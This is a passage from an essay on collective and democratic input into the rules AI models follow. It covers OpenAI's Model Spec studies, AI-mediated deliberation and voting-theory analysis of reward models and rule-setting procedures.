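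OpenAI's exercises concern its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) later reported a study of about the same size. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each, all written by language models. Another model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. Where they disagreed, a researcher or a model drafted changes to the Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of these changes, deferred others and set aside the rest, without a vote by the participants.

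In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the same study to find out why people preferred some answers to others. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had AI agents interview people and then speak for them in a discussion. Another model, the Policy Writer, revised a draft policy after each round. In the main study, 746 people used this process to divide a budget between AI safety priorities. They preferred it to a single AI model that interviewed them and wrote the policy alone, but most preferred to join the discussion themselves. Anthis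 and colleagues also mention Deliberation.io, a platform that Washington, D.C.'s technology office deployed in 2025 for public discussion.

| Exercise | Who writes the options | What people judge | How judgements combine | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and Polis | participants | single statements | approval across clusters | the organisers |
| Habermas Machine | a language model | four group statements | Schulze's rule | the group's vote |
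| OpenAI's Model Spec study | language models | four answers to a prompt | comparison with the Spec's ranking | OpenAI's reviewers |
| Pluralistic agents | participants' agents | nothing directly, since agents discuss drafts | a model revises the draft | the same model |

### What models learn from pairwise comparisons

People also influence AI models by picking the better of two answers, which gives companies comparisons to use in training. A reward model then gives each answer *y* a score *r*(*y*), and the company trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a random person prefers *y* to *z* is σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

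Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain which voting rule this amounts to. With unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the best-fitting scores satisfy

share of comparisons that *y* wins = average over *z* of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)).

The right side rises with *r*(*y*), so the answer that wins the largest share of its comparisons scores highest. This is the Borda rule, which ranks options by their average vote share against all the others. A Condorcet winner always scores above average because it wins more than half the votes against every rival, but it may not come first.

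*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Three people rank blue first, red second and green third. The other two rank red first, green second and blue third. Blue is the majority's favourite, but red gets the higher score because it wins seven of its ten individual comparisons and blue wins only six.

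The next stage of training can magnify this small gap. In theory, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(*βr*(*y*)), where *β* measures how strongly the training favours high scores. If the three colours start out equally likely, red's probability becomes about 51 percent and blue's 38 percent when *β* is 1. When *β* is 10, red's probability is about 95 percent.

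When majorities cycle, the reward model gives the highest score to the answer with the highest average win rate, which depends on the other answers in the set. In the earlier example with options P, Q, R and S, P wins about 64 percent of its comparisons, Q and R each win 56 percent, and S wins 25 percent, so the reward model would choose P. But if the set contained five nearly identical versions of P, R would come first, because R beats each of them. This is a real risk because language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer. In a perfectly balanced cycle, such as the one among A, B and C, the scores are equal, and chance variations in training may decide which answer comes first.

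Some companies take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winners. Halpern and colleagues point out that this turns the Borda rule into Copeland's rule, which counts pairwise victories. Copeland's rule would choose blue in the colour example, but P, Q and R would tie.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose training models towards a maximal lottery instead. Their method replaces the scores with a search for the mix of answers that does best against its strongest rival. In the colour example, this mix would always give blue, and in the other example it would favour R rather than P. They report that in controlled experiments their method handled such cases better than standard training.

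A lottery suits a chatbot better than it suits a committee, because a chatbot answers the same question many times and can give each answer in proportion to its probability. But two people with the same symptoms could then get different medical advice purely by chance. A company that wants one published rule would have to draw from the lottery once and keep the result.

### Whether a Condorcet winner exists

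Good measurements of how often judgements of AI behaviour form cycles are hard to find. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* shows that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, even in a model where some answers are generally more popular than others. But the preferences in that result are assumed, not measured, and there can still be a Condorcet winner when other answers form a cycle.

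Researchers could use OpenAI's published data to measure how often there is no Condorcet winner, and compare that with the roughly 18 percent expected if a very large group ranked four answers at random. But an average of only about 17 people contributed to each prompt. If 55 percent of the population prefers one answer to another, a random sample of 17 will show the opposite majority about a third of the time. The samples could therefore contain cycles that the population doesn't have, or miss cycles that it does.

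Other datasets may be worse for this purpose. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that alignment datasets filter out examples with low agreement. Cycles are most likely in those examples, because each person can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a three-way cycle, so the majorities can average at most two-thirds.

We know as little about the number of dimensions. The prompts in Hitzig and colleagues' data average 15.4 criteria each. For a question about universal basic income, participants wanted data from pilot projects, arguments on both sides, history and a discussion of work incentives. People who want one of these things may also want another, so the criteria aren't 15 separate dimensions. But there are no parties to align opinions on AI behaviour, as there are in elections. OpenAI found that the gaps between participants and its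 Spec clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. Some people may want a more permissive model on all three, but others surely want it to be permissive about politics and strict about sex.

A Condorcet winner is therefore plausible for a narrow question about how far a model should go in one direction, but we should expect none for a whole document like the Model Spec.

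### Whether people can vote on rules as texts

A vote between two texts also assumes that voters can tell from the texts what the model will do. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. People can interpret this rule in different ways, and so can models, which would then rank answers differently. Two people who want opposite behaviour could both vote for the same text because each expects it to produce the behaviour they want.

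In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares AI models to judges who have to apply old rules to new cases, and asks whether natural language can settle truly new situations in advance. When rules and precedents run out, judges fall back on values, and a model would have to do something similar.

Vague texts can also hide disagreement. Anthis and colleagues first asked their agents to write open-ended policies on behalf of simulated people, who were satisfied so easily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Lasting disagreement appeared only when the agents had to divide a fixed budget. Real people are probably harder to please than simulated ones, but a vague text may still win because everybody reads their own view into it.

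An organiser can reduce the problem by attaching sample answers to each text and saying which model will interpret it. Numerical settings with worked examples are even easier to compare.

The length of the texts is another difficulty. OpenAI showed participants prompts and answers instead of asking them to read the whole Model Spec. Voters could likewise judge two rival documents by comparing the answers a model gives under each. Suppose someone would prefer document A's answer on 60 percent of all possible prompts. If they see five random prompts and vote for the document that does better on them, they will choose document B about 32 percent of the time. With 20 prompts, the figure is still about 19 percent.

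In a large panel, such errors mostly cancel out. Suppose 60 percent of a panel of 1,000 prefer A in this sense, the other 40 percent prefer B just as clearly, and each member sees five different random prompts. A's expected share of the vote falls to about 54 percent, but A still wins about 99 percent of the time. If everyone sees the same five prompts, the errors may not cancel, and whoever picks the prompts has some of the power of a chair who picks the proposals. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback it received.

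### Whether anyone would propose it

Writing a good rule is harder for a proposer than naming a number on a scale. Hitzig and colleagues had to remove criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or contradictory, such as a request to "be neutral and take a position on one side". To propose a compromise, a person also has to know what would count as one, and hardly anyone knows how opinions on AI behaviour are spread.

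Gersbach and Valkanova suggest a variant for citizens' assemblies in which two randomly chosen groups develop proposals and the whole assembly votes between them. Groups would probably write better texts than individuals. But with only two proposals, neither group has to worry about later ones unless there are further rounds.

AI agents could also draft proposals for the people they represent. In Anthis and colleagues' simulations of 5,947 discussions, people had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Their influence also depended on which company's model the agent used. A vote would remove some of these advantages, because the length of an agent's messages doesn't affect how votes are counted. But a better model might still find proposals that others miss, so it would be safest to give everyone the same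 one.

### Whether the majority should decide

Even if all of this worked, a majority's choice could be a bad rule for a minority. Chooi and colleagues imagine 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult and everyone is indifferent among the neutral statements, Schulze's rule picks the insult. The insult is also the Condorcet winner, so it would be VRP's target too.

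Chooi and colleagues would rather use Moulin's proportional veto core, which gives every group veto power in proportion to its size. A group with 30 percent of the voters can block an option if its members all prefer more than 70 percent of the possible options to it. Suppose 55 percent of people want a setting of 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, the other 45 percent want 8, and all settings count equally. The Condorcet winner is 2. But the people at 8 can block it, because they prefer everything above 2, which is 80 percent of the scale, and they need only more than 55 percent. The only setting that neither side can block is 4.5.

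This standard also suits random proposals better than the Condorcet winner does. If we require a group to find slightly more options before it can block one, say 5 percent more, at least 5 percent of all the options will pass. A sample of 59 random texts will then contain one that passes with a probability of at least 95 percent, although identifying it takes many more comparisons. By contrast, the Condorcet winner may be a single text that no random sample would contain.

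The difficulty is in defining "all possible options". If a language model generates the texts and most of them favour one side, that side gets a stronger veto. A simpler protection is to keep some rights out of the vote, or to let users change the setting themselves. OpenAI says that no single set of behaviours is likely to suit everyone, but also that defaults are powerful, so the vote still matters even if users can change their settings.

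Majority voting also ignores how strongly people feel. In the colour example, blue is the majority's favourite but the last choice of the other two people, while red is nobody's last choice. If the two dislike blue intensely and the three like it only slightly better than red, red may well be the better choice. The Borda rule picks red, but only because green is on the list. Without green, blue would win by three votes to two, even though everyone would feel the same about blue and red.

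An organiser could ask people directly how much they care, as Hitzig and colleagues did with their ratings, but people have a reason to exaggerate when ratings decide the outcome. Exaggeration doesn't help in VRP, but a majority that barely cares can still outvote a minority that cares a lot. I think this is tolerable for settings where nobody suffers serious harm, and that other settings shouldn't be decided by a simple majority vote.

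Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, argue that the main reason for public input is uncertainty about which rules are right. If experts could show that a rule was correct, that would justify imposing it. But because reasonable people disagree and ethical theories conflict, supporters of public input hope that a fair procedure can justify the rule instead.

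Supporters sometimes add that large groups are good at finding the right answer. Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority of a very large group is almost certainly right. Steingrüber and Baum object that experts could also hold a vote and appeal to the same theorem, and that the theorem assumes that a correct answer exists, which is itself uncertain. They see more promise in combining public and expert input, for example by letting experts add considerations that the public missed or veto particular ones. Participants in OpenAI's study judged single conversations, so they had little reason to think about risks that appear only at scale, such as mass political manipulation. Before a vote, experts could rule out options that carry such risks.

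Legitimacy is harder to secure than a good result. The political case for a vote is strongest if an AI model's rules coerce people, and in Steingrüber and Baum's view its supporters still have to show that they do. Someone who can easily switch to another model is hardly coerced by the first, which is one reason Steingrüber and Baum also want safeguards against monopoly. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that everyone an AI system affects should have a say, including people who don't use it. They also point out that important decisions come much earlier, such as whether to build a system for some purpose. A vote on a model's tone would therefore do little for people who think the model shouldn't exist.

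### One rule on a scale from 0 to 10

Suppose a company wants to decide how readily its model gives medical detail. At 0, the model only tells people to see a doctor. At 5, it explains likely causes and usual treatments, and at 10, it gives everything a specialist's handbook would, including doses. Each whole number comes with sample answers. The current setting is 3, and a panel of 101 people has these preferences:

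| Preferred setting | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 13 | 7 | 3 |

The median is 6. As before, losses are squared distances, and we assume that members who are equally far from both options vote for the proposal. A member at 2 who proposes first could leave the setting at 3. The last proposer could then get anything from 3 to 9 passed, so the member's expected loss would be 18.4. Proposing 6 gives a certain loss of 16. Every other member also does best to propose 6, wherever the vote starts, so two rounds are enough.

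If members propose their own favourites without thinking ahead, six rounds starting from 3 end at exactly 6 about 64 percent of the time and between 5 and 7 about 98 percent of the time. That is probably close enough for a setting that nobody can define very precisely.

Now suppose that medical experts rule out everything above 7. The Condorcet winner is still 6, but the cautious members have less to fear, because the last proposer can't go above 7. For the member at 2, leaving the setting at 3 now has an expected loss of only 14.6, so this member no longer proposes 6, and neither do the members at 3. The procedure then misses the Condorcet winner 15 percent of the time with two rounds and about 3 percent with three. Expert limits can therefore make an extra round worthwhile, even when they don't exclude the median. If the experts rule out everything above 5, which does exclude the median,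 the new Condorcet winner is 5, the allowed setting closest to the median.

The one-dimensional result is a fair guide as long as people see the question as how much detail to give. It would be a worse guide if many of them regarded any mention of doses as unacceptable, because they would have little to lose by gambling. If people wanted plenty of detail for adults and very little for teenagers, the result would not work as a guide, and the company should hold a separate vote for each group of users.

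### A package of three rules

Suppose the company instead asks about three permissions at once: giving drug doses, stating opinions on contested political questions, and writing graphic violence in fiction. For each permission, 20 percent of the panel want that one and no other. The remaining 40 percent want all three. Everyone prefers packages that differ from their ideal on fewer permissions. These preferences match those of the online community with three rules, so 60 percent support each permission, but no package is a Condorcet winner.

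In VRP, the result would depend heavily on who is drawn to propose last. If all three permissions stand when the last round begins, there is a 60 percent chance that the last proposer wants only one of them. That person's best option is to propose removing all three, which passes with 60 percent of the vote. If no permissions stand when the last round begins, there is a 60 percent chance of ending with one and a 40 percent chance of ending with two. Whether the model gives drug doses could therefore depend on whom the lottery picked, even though 60 percent of the panel want it to.

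Separate votes would adopt all three permissions, even though 60 percent of the panel, like the majority in the online community, would rather have none of them. This result is awkward, but probably less awkward than letting the last proposer decide.

Splitting a package into separate votes works badly when the right answer to one question depends on the answer to another. For example, OpenAI notes that its participants judged erotic content without weighing it against children's safety. A company could put such a rule and its safeguard to the vote as a single option and keep unrelated rules separate. It should also stop proposers from attaching a popular rule to an unrelated one, because that could rebuild the package it had split.

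### What the organiser has to settle

The number of rounds should be fixed and public from the start. Two are enough in the simplest case, but three to six give some protection against proposers who misjudge the median or hope for a lucky draw. Voters have to study a new proposal each round, so extra rounds add little work when the proposals are positions on a scale, but a lot when they are long texts.

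The current rule is the natural starting point, because people know it and it stays in place if no proposal beats it. The starting point hardly matters after a few rounds if the options lie on a single scale, but it may affect the outcome a lot if each option is a package covering several issues. In that case, a company could favour its own preferences by choosing where the voting starts.

The organiser should draw each proposer from the same panel that votes, and only when that proposer's round begins, so that nobody knows in advance who will be last. Who is on the panel matters more than how proposers are drawn. OpenAI's participants had to read English and about a third lived in the United States, so their median may differ from that of the people the model affects. Bachmann and colleagues think that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages, and that these weights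 should be decided democratically.

Finally, the organiser has to decide whether to publish the distribution of views before the first round. VRP's proposers can propose the median only if they know roughly where it is. If they don't and the group is finite, proposals and votes reveal information about it, and Gersbach and Valkanova note that the analysis then becomes much harder. A survey would solve most of this problem, although people might exaggerate their views to influence the proposers.

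A company that has asked everyone for their preferred setting could adopt the median answer. People would then have no reason to exaggerate, and nobody would have to vote. Gersbach and Valkanova designed VRP for groups without a central authority that can commit to such a rule. An AI company is such an authority, at least if people trust it to keep its word. For a single scale, the main advantage of VRP would therefore be that people can see the votes for themselves. VRP could help more when nobody can list the options in advance, as with the wording of a long document, but its theorems don't apply in that case.
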